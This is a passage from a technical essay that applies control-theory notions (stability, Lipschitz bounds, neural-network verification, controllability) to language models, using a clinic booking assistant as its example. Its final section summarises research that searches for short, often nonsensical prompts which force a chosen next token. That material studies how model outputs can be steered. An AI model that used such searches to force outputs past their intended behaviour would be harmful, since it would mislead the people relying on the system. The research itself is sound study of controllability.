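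A system that passes the stricter test could still settle in the wrong place. For example, an estimate that rises by 10 minutes, then 5, then 2.5 and so on passes the test but ends up 20 minutes too high. To show that a system returns to the right behaviour, an engineer has to specify that behaviour as a reference and measure the system's distance from it. The measure must also cover the system's memory, because a fault can remain there while the outputs are normal for a while. The distance should be zero only at the reference, and should shrink by at least a fixed proportion at every step from every state in a stated range.

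The original condition can still be useful as an alarm, because operators can calculate D(t) from the outputs without knowing the right answer. A rise in D(t) shows that the system's behaviour is changing faster.

### Tiny disturbances in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested how sensitive this text is to tiny changes in the model's input. Before each run, they added a random change with a total size of about 0.0003 to 0.0005 to the numbers that represent the prompt. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, and greedy decoding, so chance played no part in choosing each token.

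They then tried to estimate the Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which a small distance between two runs grows if it grows in proportion to e^(λt). A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos. At 0.1 per token, for example, the distance would double about every seven tokens. They also counted how many tokens two runs generated before they first differed.

About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced identical text, and the distance between their internal numbers sometimes even shrank. Then one run chose a different token, which became part of its context, and the two runs quickly moved apart. Exponential curves generally fitted these jumps badly, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that they can't get a robust overall estimate of the exponent.

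They also restricted the model's attention to its most recent tokens to test how the disturbance travels. The runs never separated when each token could attend only to itself. They separated almost at once with very short windows, and later with long ones. With medium-sized windows they stayed together, because the disturbed prompt dropped out of the window before any token had changed. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward.

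The case for chaos is weaker. Strictly defined, chaos concerns arbitrarily small disturbances and endless runs, but computer arithmetic rounds small differences away and greedy decoding ends in a cycle. The measurements of whole runs also come from only one model. On a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, Jaca and colleagues studied how disturbances grow from layer to layer, not from token to token. They found that attention and the feed-forward parts of each layer amplify disturbances, while normalisation, which rescales the numbers, counteracts this.

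Patients could not cause such a disturbance, since they change whole words. Rounding differences between computers might, and Jaca and colleagues cite work in which these led to different outputs. At the clinic, two runs with the same text may therefore differ even without random sampling. The bookings could still be the same, because two wordings can describe the same appointment.

### Repeated paraphrasing and self-conversation

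Other loops settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences and then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase is one step, and the current text is the state. The texts tended to alternate between two similar versions rather than keep changing to new wordings.

Wang and colleagues measure this repetition by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. The score is 1 minus the average edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, so the repetition was only approximate. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, so the evidence for a two-step cycle comes from their comparisons of all 15 rounds, in which even-numbered texts resembled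 one another more than they resembled odd-numbered ones.

They also tried to disturb the pattern, which makes this closer to a stability test than the chain-of-thought experiment was. They edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The alternation persisted when they chose randomly among four prompts and when they rotated among four models. Higher temperatures weakened it, but very high ones produced nonsense.

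Part of the effect comes from the experiment's selection method, which kept the most probable of ten candidate texts in each round. Choosing at random instead made the texts less repetitive, with little loss of meaning. A cycle in wording may also be harmless. If the clinic's assistant rewrote a patient's notes after every session, it could alternate forever between "needs step-free access" and "requires a step-free room", and the clinic would have a problem only if the requirement disappeared.

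Conversations between two copies of a model form a different kind of loop, because each call receives the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for each topic. Debates with the same opening moved apart over time into regions characteristic of each model. When they repeated some debates with three random seeds, or with neutral roles instead of opposing ones, the conversations moved into similar regions.

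Ko and Geiping's main score is less convincing than their plots and repeated runs. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they treat anything above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate. But the average squared distance between two sets always equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spreads of both sets. So no model can score below 1, and two models with identical final replies would score 2.

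Ko and Geiping also summarise a 2025 report by Anthropic. In over 90% of conversations between copies of the company's Claude Opus 4 model, the topic moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then the conversation turned to symbols with a very small vocabulary. Results like these show where conversations tend to go. Showing that the end point is stable would require longer runs and a test that pushes a conversation away from the end point to see whether it returns.

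### Models retrained on their own output

In a much slower loop, developers train a model, its output enters the next training set, and they train again. Each step is one round of training, and the state includes the training data. The usual worry is model collapse, in which the model loses variety or accuracy from one generation to the next.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model trained repeatedly on data that includes its own outputs. Developers keep all the old data and add each new output. The model samples from a finite list of outputs, and after each round of training, its probability for each output approximately matches that output's share of the data. The paper finds that the result depends on the sampling temperature.

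Suppose 60% of the example replies in the training data offer Thursday and 40% offer Friday. At a temperature of 1, the model samples with those probabilities. The shares drift by chance, but the drift is finite and is smaller when the original dataset is larger. Marchi and colleagues compare this to a marginally stable system, because nothing returns the shares to their original values and even a tiny consistent bias can move them away.

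At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the model outputs Thursday 69% of the time. These outputs raise Thursday's share of the data, which raises its probability in the next round. If the random draws are averaged out, Thursday's share reaches 90% when the dataset has grown about 11-fold, and 99% when it has grown about 119-fold. With more than two options, low temperatures almost always lead to a single surviving output. At high temperatures, some outputs may disappear, and the rest become equally likely.

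The proof by Marchi and colleagues uses a Lyapunov function. For any group of outputs, it is the difference between the largest and smallest probabilities after they are rescaled to add up to 1, so it is zero only if the probabilities are equal. For Thursday and Friday, the difference starts at 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.10, and sampling at 0.5 raises it to 0.38. High temperatures therefore push the data towards equal shares, and low temperatures push them away. Stability is undesirable here because the model at equilibrium no longer reflects the original data.

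Fresh real data can limit the damage. If 60% of all new real replies offer Thursday and the temperature is 0.5, the same averaged calculation gives these long-run shares:

| Real share of each new batch | Long-run share of Thursday |
|---|---|
| 90% | 61% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 96% |

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for a loop without this bias. The real data follow a normal distribution, and each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current model, without labels. The developers keep all the data and refit the mean and the variances. Convergence depends on the product, in each round, of the real share of the new batch and that batch's share of the whole pool. The estimates converge to the true values if and only if these products sum to infinity.

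With batches of equal size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so the model recovers the truth. If the real share falls in proportion to 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error remains. Even with no new real data, the error stays bounded. With 1,000 original samples, the typical error in the mean never exceeds about 4.5% of a standard deviation.

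However, convergence can be too slow to be useful in practice. Turgeman and Tirer prove that it becomes arbitrarily slow as the share of generated data approaches 100%. Their setup implies that an existing error in the mean halves, on average, once the pool has grown by a factor of 2^(1/r), where r is the share of real data. The pool must therefore grow by a factor of 16 if 25% of the data is real, but by a factor of about 10^30 if only 1% is.

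The two results are consistent because Turgeman and Tirer's model samples from exactly the distribution it has learned, while a temperature other than 1 adds the same bias in every round. New real data can average out chance errors but only partly offset a bias. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images. One approximation in the method is enough to cause progressive drift, even with fresh data in each round.

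Results are much worse if developers discard the old data and train only on the latest output. When each generation fits a normal distribution to 100 samples from the previous one, using the same formula for the variance as Turgeman and Tirer, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it is 37% of its original value. *SIGMA (2026)* distinguishes two further loops, one in which each generation starts again from the same base model and one in which it starts from the previous generation's weights. In the second loop, the weights are also part of the state, and small changes in them can build up.

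General claims about collapse are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, but in the Thursday example, a batch with 10% generated data shifts the long-run share by only one percentage point. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) more carefully states that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data and how the sample size changes.

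The 1/t counterexample also applies to experiments. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) retrained language models for ten generations, and infers from the shrinking change per generation between the seventh and the tenth that they were converging. An exponential curve fitted to the changes for one model, LLaMA-2, predicts that 95% of the movement will be over by generation 17. On that curve, the change in generation 10 would be 58% of the change in generation 7. If the changes shrank like 1/t, it would be 70%. A few noisy measurements can't easily separate these two cases, but under 1/t the model would drift endlessly instead of approaching a limit. The five runs became more alike, which supports a common end point, although runs that drift in the same direction can also become more alike.

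### A procedure for testing stability

Before calling the assistant stable, the clinic should write down the reference behaviour, the disturbance, the distance and the time step. For example, the clinic might ask whether a false line in a patient's notes makes later sessions worse.

1. **Reference behaviour.** Patients ask for different things in each session, so there is no constant behaviour to return to. The reference can be a second copy of the assistant that handles the same simulated patients without the false line.
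2. **Disturbance.** After the third session, the tester adds "no longer needs step-free access" to the notes of a patient who uses a wheelchair. The record should state whether this happens once or repeatedly, and which other false lines the test covers.
3. **Distance.** The tester counts offers of unsuitable rooms and subtracts the number from the undisturbed copy. Differences in wording don't count.
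4. **Time step.** One step is one session, and the test covers 20 sessions.

The model's random choices make runs differ even without a disturbance, so the tester needs many pairs of runs. Suppose the undisturbed copies offer unsuitable rooms in 2% of sessions. If the disturbed copies do so in 30% of sessions at first, then 16%, 9% and 5%, the excess over 2% roughly halves each time, as one would expect from a stable system. If the rate stays at 30%, the disturbance has not grown, but the assistant has not recovered either. This test covers only the chosen false lines and 20 sessions. A guarantee for every state would need a proof like the one for the mass.

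The tester should also read the notes at the end of the test. The assistant may offer suitable rooms for 20 sessions only because the patient happens to mention her wheelchair each time. If the false line is still in the notes, the assistant can send her to a room up a flight of stairs the first time she doesn't mention the wheelchair.

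## Deriving bounds from a network's weights

The proof for the mass on its spring needed only four coefficients. A trained network also consists of coefficients, and its developer knows all of them, so a natural question is what the developer can prove from them.

### What an explicit equation contains

Ullrich and colleagues compare equations and networks using the populations of a predator and its prey. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model in ecology, describe how fast each population grows:

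growth of prey = prey × (birth rate − eating rate × predators)

growth of predators = predators × (breeding rate × prey − death rate)

All four rates have a biological meaning. Suppose they are 1, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.5 per year, in order of appearance. Both populations then stay constant at 100 prey and 50 predators. If a disease doubles the predators' death rate to 1, the equilibrium number of prey rises to 200, while the number of predators stays at 50. An ecologist can work this out before any such disease occurs.

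The equations also support a proof about every pair of positive populations. The quantity

V = breeding rate × prey − death rate × ln(prey) + eating rate × predators − birth rate × ln(predators)

stays constant along every run. It is lowest at the equilibrium and rises in all directions from there, so populations that start near the equilibrium stay near it. They circle it without ever settling, like a pendulum without friction.

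Ullrich and colleagues suggest that a long short-term memory network, a kind of recurrent network, could learn to predict the same populations from data. A small one with 32 numbers in its hidden state has about 4,500 weights, none of which is the death rate. They also point out that control engineers can separate a system's parameters from its behaviour over time, while a neural network combines the two. For example, a network trained on many valleys might use part of its hidden state to record that the predators in this valley die unusually fast. The death rate is a fixed parameter in the equations, but here it would be part of a state that changes over time.

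Even so, Ullrich and colleagues hold that the network's parameters include the meaning of the four rates "and more". Their "common alignment postulate" uses two operators to translate the parameters of the network and of the equations into a common space of meanings. They then assume, without argument, that the network's meanings include those of the equations. They don't define the operators or the space, and their example restates the claim for a recurrent network without training one.

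The claim can also be false. If every record in the training data shows 100 prey and 50 predators, a network that repeats the last record makes no errors on that data, but it contains no information about how fast either population grows. Control engineers therefore require data that vary enough to reveal the parameters, a condition called persistent excitation.

An ecologist could test a weaker version of the postulate by running the trained network from different starting populations. With the rates above, prey should grow by 20% a year when there are 40 predators and shrink by 20% when there are 60. A straight line through those two points gives the eating rate of 0.02 and the birth rate of 1. If the network's predictions fall on that line, it has learned those two rates, at least for the populations tested.

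A language model has an explicit equation in the sense that Krishnamurthy writes the whole calculation from tokens to probabilities in a few lines, using symbols for the learned matrices. An engineer can therefore analyze the equation mathematically, but it has no parameter like the death rate that the engineer could change.

### Linearising around a point

The simplest method approximates the network as linear near one input. The engineer calculates the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For a recurrent network at an equilibrium, the Jacobian has the same role as the four coefficients of the mass. If it shrinks every part of a small disturbance, the equilibrium is stable.

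This requires a network that is smooth near the chosen point, and the result doesn't show how far from that point it holds. Consider two systems, each with a single number x as its state:

next x = 0.5x + 0.5x³

next x = 0.5x + 50x³

Both systems have the same linear approximation at zero, where small disturbances halve at each step. But the first system returns to zero only from starting points between −1 and 1, and the second only from those between −0.1 and 0.1. From further out, x grows without limit.

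Ordinary machine-learning software can calculate how one output of a very large network responds to its inputs, so size rarely rules this method out. Text is a bigger difficulty because patients change whole words. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" may move the numbers that represent the word well outside the range where the approximation is accurate.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound covers all distances at once. A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for any two inputs a and b,

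size of f(a) − f(b) ≤ L × size of (a − b)

A bound below 1 on a recurrent network's state update would guarantee that any two runs with the same inputs move closer together at every step, wherever they started. Control engineers call this contraction, and it implies that the effect of any single disturbance to the state dies out.

Multiplying the bounds of the layers gives a bound for the whole network with the least computation. The bound for a layer's weight matrix is its norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, has a bound of 1. This calculation works for ordinary feedforward networks of almost any size, but the resulting bound can be far too large.

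The following example is the author's own. Let

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x)

A network f copies its input x to two neurons in its first layer and subtracts one neuron's output from the other's in its second. The result is always zero, so the smallest Lipschitz bound for f is 0. Each layer's weights have norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2. A residual block that outputs x + f(x) then has a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, and twelve such blocks in a row have a bound of 3^12 = 531,441. Their output always equals their input, so their true gain is 1.

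The error arises because the second layer stretches an input most when the input's two numbers change in opposite directions. The first layer always changes them by the same amount, but multiplying the norms discards that information.

Semidefinite programming recovers some of it. A semidefinite program is an optimisation problem whose unknowns form a matrix that must satisfy a kind of positivity condition, and standard software can solve it. For a network, the program uses the fact that when a ReLU's input changes, its output changes in the same direction by between 0% and 100% of the input change. Solving it gives the smallest bound that follows from applying this fact to all the neurons together.

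In the example, this reduces the bound for f from 2 to 1. The method still allows one neuron to pass on the whole change while the other blocks it, which can't happen because both receive the same x. The bound for a residual block is therefore 2, and for twelve blocks it is 2^12 = 4,096. Analysing all twelve together doesn't improve it, because the method still allows this impossible combination in every block. An analysis that used the fact that the two neurons are identical would give the exact answer.

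Semidefinite programs also take a lot of computation to solve. In the basic version, the matrix has at least one row and one column per neuron, so 10,000 neurons require at least 100 million entries, and the solving time grows even faster than the number of entries. Researchers reduce the computation by splitting the problem into layers. No team in the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers mentions semidefinite programming when describing its method.

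### Why attention has no global bound

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this in 2021, and an example with three tokens is enough to check it. Each token is a single number, which also serves as its query, key and value. The relevance score of one token for another is the product of their numbers. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and attention uses those weights to average the values.

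Let the tokens be 0, 100 and −100. The first token's scores are all 0, so the weights are equal and its output is 0. Changing the first token to 0.01 changes its scores for the other two to 1 and −1. This shifts most of the weight to the token 100, and the output rises to about 57.5, more than 5,700 times the change in the input. For tokens 0, a and −a, the output's rate of change at zero is (1 + 2a²)/3, which has no upper limit as a grows.

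The score makes attention sensitive to small changes in its input. Krishnamurthy describes attention as a bilinear step followed by softmax and a weighted sum. The bilinear step computes the score by multiplying one token's numbers by another's, so when the tokens are far apart, a tiny change in one of them can redirect the attention from one distant value to another.

Layer normalisation changes this result. It subtracts the mean from each token's vector and divides by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, which limits the vector's norm. For GPT-2 small, with 768 numbers per token, the limit is √768, or about 28, before a learned rescaling. Attention has a finite Lipschitz bound on inputs of limited size, so a layer that normalises before applying attention has one too.

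The finite bound is too large to be useful, however. If a token's numbers are almost equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small differences. GPT-2 adds 0.00001 to the variance to prevent division by zero, but this still allows a magnification of about 316. Over twelve layers, this factor alone compounds to 10^30. In the experiments on chains of thought described earlier, normalisation usually dampened disturbances, but a Lipschitz bound has to cover the worst case.

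Developers can instead train a network to have a small bound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that such training lowers transformers' accuracy and yields guarantees only for very small changes. The three-token example suggests a reason: attention is useful because it can switch sharply between tokens, and a cap on the output's rate of change limits how sharply it can switch.

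### Reachability and neural-network verifiers

A verifier's result is narrower than a Lipschitz bound because it covers only a given set of inputs and a given requirement on the output. The verifier tries to prove that the network's output meets the requirement for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't. To do so, it calculates a set that contains every output the network can produce for those inputs. This set is an outer approximation of the reachable set.

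The function relu(x) − relu(x), with x between −1 and 1, shows how the main methods work. Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest values of each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds their difference between −1 and 1.

A zonotope also records which quantities vary together. It describes a set by a centre and several shared terms, each varying between fixed limits. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that a verifier can pass a zonotope through a linear layer exactly, and that it encloses a nonlinear layer with a linear approximation plus an error interval. Here, relu(x) always lies within 0.25 of 0.5x + 0.25. In the difference between the two neurons, the terms in x cancel but the two errors remain, so the result lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

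The verifier can get the exact answer by splitting the inputs at x = 0. When x is positive, both neurons equal x, and when it is negative, both are zero, so their difference is 0 in each case. Splitting repeatedly and discarding the parts already proved is called branch and bound.

Splitting can take extremely long, because 100 neurons that might be either active or inactive give up to 2^100 cases. The verification problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that their proofs are correct but they may fail to give an answer. Using the weights is still much better than querying the network from outside. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that a verifier with access only to outputs must, in the worst case, try every input.

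*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on the same problems, with a time limit for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear approximations with branch and bound, and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A deliberately minimal program, entered as a baseline, decided 1,551, which means many of the problems were fairly easy.

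| Network | Weights | Inputs covered by each problem | α,β-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the 150,528 values in one image | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every value of one image | 123 of 200 proved |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
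| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Ranges of 30 numbers representing a sentence | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | A whole bounded state space with two to six variables | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| Lyapunov function for a quadrotor | 275 | Ring-shaped regions around the target state | 68 proved, 12 refuted |

The number of weights alone is therefore a poor guide to what is feasible. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger transformer, but each proof concerns small changes to one image. Most neurons presumably stay active or stay inactive across all those changes, so they need no approximation. In attention, the verifier has to multiply uncertain quantities together and pass the results through softmax, and each step adds error.

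The transformers were also unusually easy to analyse. Their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which amounts to a fixed rescaling after training. The transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the designers had removed the problems for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that an unsound verifier may go undetected on the rest. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

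Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Even α,β-CROWN lost points for one answer. Vibecheck, which its developers created with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second without losing points for any answer. Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers run networks with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues therefore used a single version of the software that checks counterexamples, but borderline cases can still depend on how a computer rounds.

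### Verifying language

The sentence classifiers come closest to the clinic's needs. Some detect when a person asks whether they are talking to a robot, and others deal with medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and used a language model to convert them into lists of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists, and the verifier had to prove that every point in the box gets the same correct label.

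At the clinic, a similar classifier could pass messages about chest pain to a person. But a proof would cover only the small network that assigns the label, not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refuted cases don't show that 662 real messages would get the wrong label.

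*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to two complete language models, GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million. It tests small changes to the numbers that represent the text. The calculated error margins were too small in some cases, so the method multiplies them by a safety factor. Raising this factor from 1.5 to 2 removed every known failure in 450 tests, but it also reduced the share of certified cases from 54% to 40% for changes of size 0.002. Choosing the factor by testing gives evidence that the margins are wide enough, but does not prove it.

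*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives an exact proof of a narrower claim. At the scale of GPT-2, it verifies a specially constructed component that closes quotation marks, for a declared set of prompts. The original model's mechanism for this task remains in place and unverified, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside the declared set. The proof applies to exact fractions, while the running program uses rounded numbers. Tests connect the two but do not prove that they always agree.

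So the GPT-2 results cover either small numerical changes or one narrow task. Neither kind of result would prove that the assistant never offers a taken slot.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

For a system with a state, a verifier can check a Lyapunov function instead of following every run. The function used earlier for the mass,

V = |2 × position + velocity| + |position + velocity|

is already a small neural network. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, since |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z), so V needs four hidden neurons. A verifier could confirm that V falls by at least 10% at every step from any state in a chosen range.

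For more complicated systems, engineers train a network to serve as V, often training the controller at the same time. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where V fails to decrease. If it finds one, the engineers can add that state to the training data and retrain. If it finds none, they look for the largest value c such that every state with V below c lies in the checked region. A run that starts with V below c can never leave this set of states, because V would have to rise for it to get out.

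In the competition's quadrotor problems, each ring contains the states where V lies between two values. Such proofs often leave out the innermost states, because V and its decrease both approach zero there and small approximation errors can hide the decrease. A linear approximation can often handle the omitted states.

The proof requires equations for the system under control. The quadrotor benchmark instead uses a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor. To apply the result to a real aircraft, an engineer would also need a limit on the imitation's error. The method has been practical mainly for systems with few state variables, because the region to check grows quickly with each one. For the clinic's assistant, the state includes text and notes, and nobody has an equation for how patients reply.

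### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Engineers can also build the guarantee into the network before training. Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester designed recurrent equilibrium networks for this purpose. Such a network updates its state with a linear equation that also includes the outputs of a layer of neurons:

next state = A × state + B × neurons + C × input

neurons = σ(D × neurons + E × state + F × input)

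Here σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, and constant terms are left out. The neurons' values appear on both sides of the second equation, so the program has to solve for values that satisfy it. The "equilibrium" in the name refers to this calculation inside one step and doesn't mean that the state has stopped changing.

The designers compute the matrices from other numbers that training can change freely. Every choice of those numbers gives a contracting network, and a variant also guarantees a chosen Lipschitz bound from inputs to outputs. In a one-variable version, the update is next x = tanh(θ) × x + input. The factor tanh(θ) lies between −1 and 1 for every θ, so training can adjust θ in any way without making the update unstable.

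The guarantee holds for a network of any size, as long as the program can carry out the matrix calculations, and no verifier has to run afterwards. But it covers only the network. If the network's outputs change the environment and the environment changes the network's inputs, the engineer also needs a bound on the environment's response.

Contraction also limits memory, because the effect of every past input fades, whether the input was true or false. Suppose two runs differ only in whether the patient once mentioned a wheelchair. If the difference between their states shrinks by 1% at each step, only about 0.004% of it is left after 1,000 steps of identical input.

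### Structured state-space layers

The layers in Mamba and related models start from the classical linear description:

next state = A × state + B × input

output = C × state

In early versions of these layers, training sets the matrices, which then stay fixed. Kalman's tests for stability, controllability and observability apply to such a layer exactly as they do to the mass. The matrix A usually has a simple structure. If it is diagonal, it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, without mixing the numbers.

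Mamba makes the update depend on the current input. Each number in the state keeps a fraction e^(−Δa) of its previous value, where a is a fixed positive number and Δ is a positive step size that the layer calculates from the current token. With a = 1, a filler word might produce Δ = 0.01, so the state keeps 99% of its content. A phrase such as "Actually, make it Friday" might produce Δ = 3, which keeps only 5% and makes room for the new information. B and C also depend on the token.

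Because of this flexibility, part of the classical theory no longer applies. In a fixed linear system, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the separate responses, but this fails when the input also changes the factors. Kalman's short tests don't apply either, because they rely on fixed matrices. For a given sequence of tokens, the layer is still linear in its state, but each sequence gives a different system.

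Stability needs particular care, because switching between stable systems can be unstable. For example, a system with two numbers, x and y, might have two update rules. One halves both numbers and adds 2y to x, while the other halves both and adds 2x to y. Every disturbance dies out if either rule is repeated forever, but a typical disturbance grows about 4.5-fold every two steps if the rules alternate.

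Mamba's separate factors rule out this mechanism. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so if two runs of one layer receive the same inputs, the difference between their states cannot grow. This difference vanishes if the step sizes add up to infinity, but part of it remains forever if the step sizes shrink so fast that their sum is finite. The state also stays bounded if the layer's inputs do.

Nosrati and colleagues go further and claim that state-space models allow an analysis of language models that ensures "bounded, reliable outputs". It is reasonable to expect boundedness under conditions like those above, but this doesn't guarantee reliability, because a model with a bounded state can still give a patient the wrong date.

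Stacking layers also weakens the result. A complete model has many such layers with nonlinear operations between them, so the second layer's inputs depend on the first layer's state. If the effect of each layer's past state decays at a guaranteed rate and the operations between layers have finite Lipschitz bounds, differences between two runs still die out when both receive the same text. During generation, however, the model receives its own output. Once one run has produced "Tuesday" and the other "Thursday", their inputs differ and the guarantee no longer applies.

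Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that models with a fixed number of these layers, including Mamba's, can't track arbitrary reorderings of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture about parallel computation. For example, if five patients repeatedly swap appointments in pairs, no such model can work out in a single pass who ends up with the nine o'clock slot for every possible number of swaps. Transformers have a similar limit, but a recurrent network with a suitable nonlinear update can do the task. A language model can get around the limit by writing down the new order after each swap.

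A simpler task shows how stability and memory conflict. A network could record whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even by flipping the sign of one number in its state at each swap, which means multiplying that number by exactly −1. Mamba's standard layers can't do this because their factors are always positive. A modified layer could allow −1, but multiplying by −1 preserves the size of any error as well as that of the correct value.

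When a patient uses a wheelchair, the clinic's assistant avoids the conflict by writing "needs step-free access" in the notes. The line stays there however quickly the network's own state fades. A false line would also stay there, and none of the bounds on the layers cover it.

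## Measuring controllability and observability

The clinic wants to know whether every free slot can be booked with some ordinary request. None of the bounds derived from weights comes close to answering this for a large language model. Researchers have therefore adapted the definition of controllability to text and run models many times to see which outputs the models can produce.

### Reaching a meaning

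Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, argue that the goal should be control over meaningful sentences rather than every possible string, because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent, such as "See you on Thursday at 4:30" and "Your appointment is at half past four on Thursday". A sentence is meaningful if somebody could have assembled it from pieces of text on the internet. A model is controllable if every meaningful sentence has some starting text that makes the model almost certain to produce it within a limited number of steps.

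They conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable in this sense, but the conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. One theorem shows that the last few tokens of a conversation can be controlled if changing one particular token, with the rest of the context fixed, produces every possible model output exactly once. For GPT-2 with greedy decoding, replacing one token of the context with each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries would have to give 50,257 different next tokens. Real models don't behave like this. After "Your appointment is at half", almost any change to an earlier word leaves "past" as the next one.

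Soatto and colleagues instead postulate that the model is effectively one-to-one between meanings. Their argument depends mostly on that postulate, but their experiments mainly test whether one network can both predict tokens and represent meanings. Their definition of "well-trained" is also weaker than they need. It requires every sentence above some probability to be meaningful, but it doesn't require every meaningful sentence to be likely. A model that always wrote "See you on Thursday" would meet the definition, although it could reach only one meaning.

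### Reaching one token

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) allow any string as a prompt, objecting that an analysis limited to meaningful sentences is hard to apply in practice. They take a passage from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and choose a target token. They then search for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, makes the target the model's most likely next token. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of passage-target pairs if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens makes the target the most likely next token. Pakniyat's objection to their switching between input and initial condition doesn't affect these measurements.

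They tested three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. On 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, the search found a prompt that made the article's actual next token the model's most likely output over 97% of the time. On 25 passages, it did the same for the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely at least 85% of the time. When the targets were spread evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Among the targets reached, unlikely tokens did not need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones, and a four-token prompt was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

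These percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. The search also uses the model's weights to pick tokens and doesn't require the prompt to make sense. A patient writing ordinary sentences has far fewer inputs to choose from than someone deliberately searching for a strange output, who may be able to use any input.

We can infer little about a whole reply from a result about one token. To book a slot, the assistant has to write a tool request of perhaps 20 tokens, and one prompt has to produce all of them. The chance of this can't be estimated as 0.97^20, because the experiment allowed a new prompt for each target. Counting the possible prompts does give a firm limit on what is reachable. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10^48 prompts of up to ten tokens and 10^96 strings of 20 tokens. With greedy decoding, each prompt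 gives one reply, so at most about one 20-token string in 10^48 is reachable from any given passage. Most of those strings are gibberish, so this doesn't rule out any particular useful reply, but it shows that short prompts can't make a model controllable over all strings.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer. The layer outputs weighted averages, to which both the passage and the prompt contribute. If the passage's contribution points partly away from the target, the prompt has to cancel that part, and each prompt token can cancel only so much. A target is unreachable with k prompt tokens if

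unwanted part of the output without a prompt > k × γ

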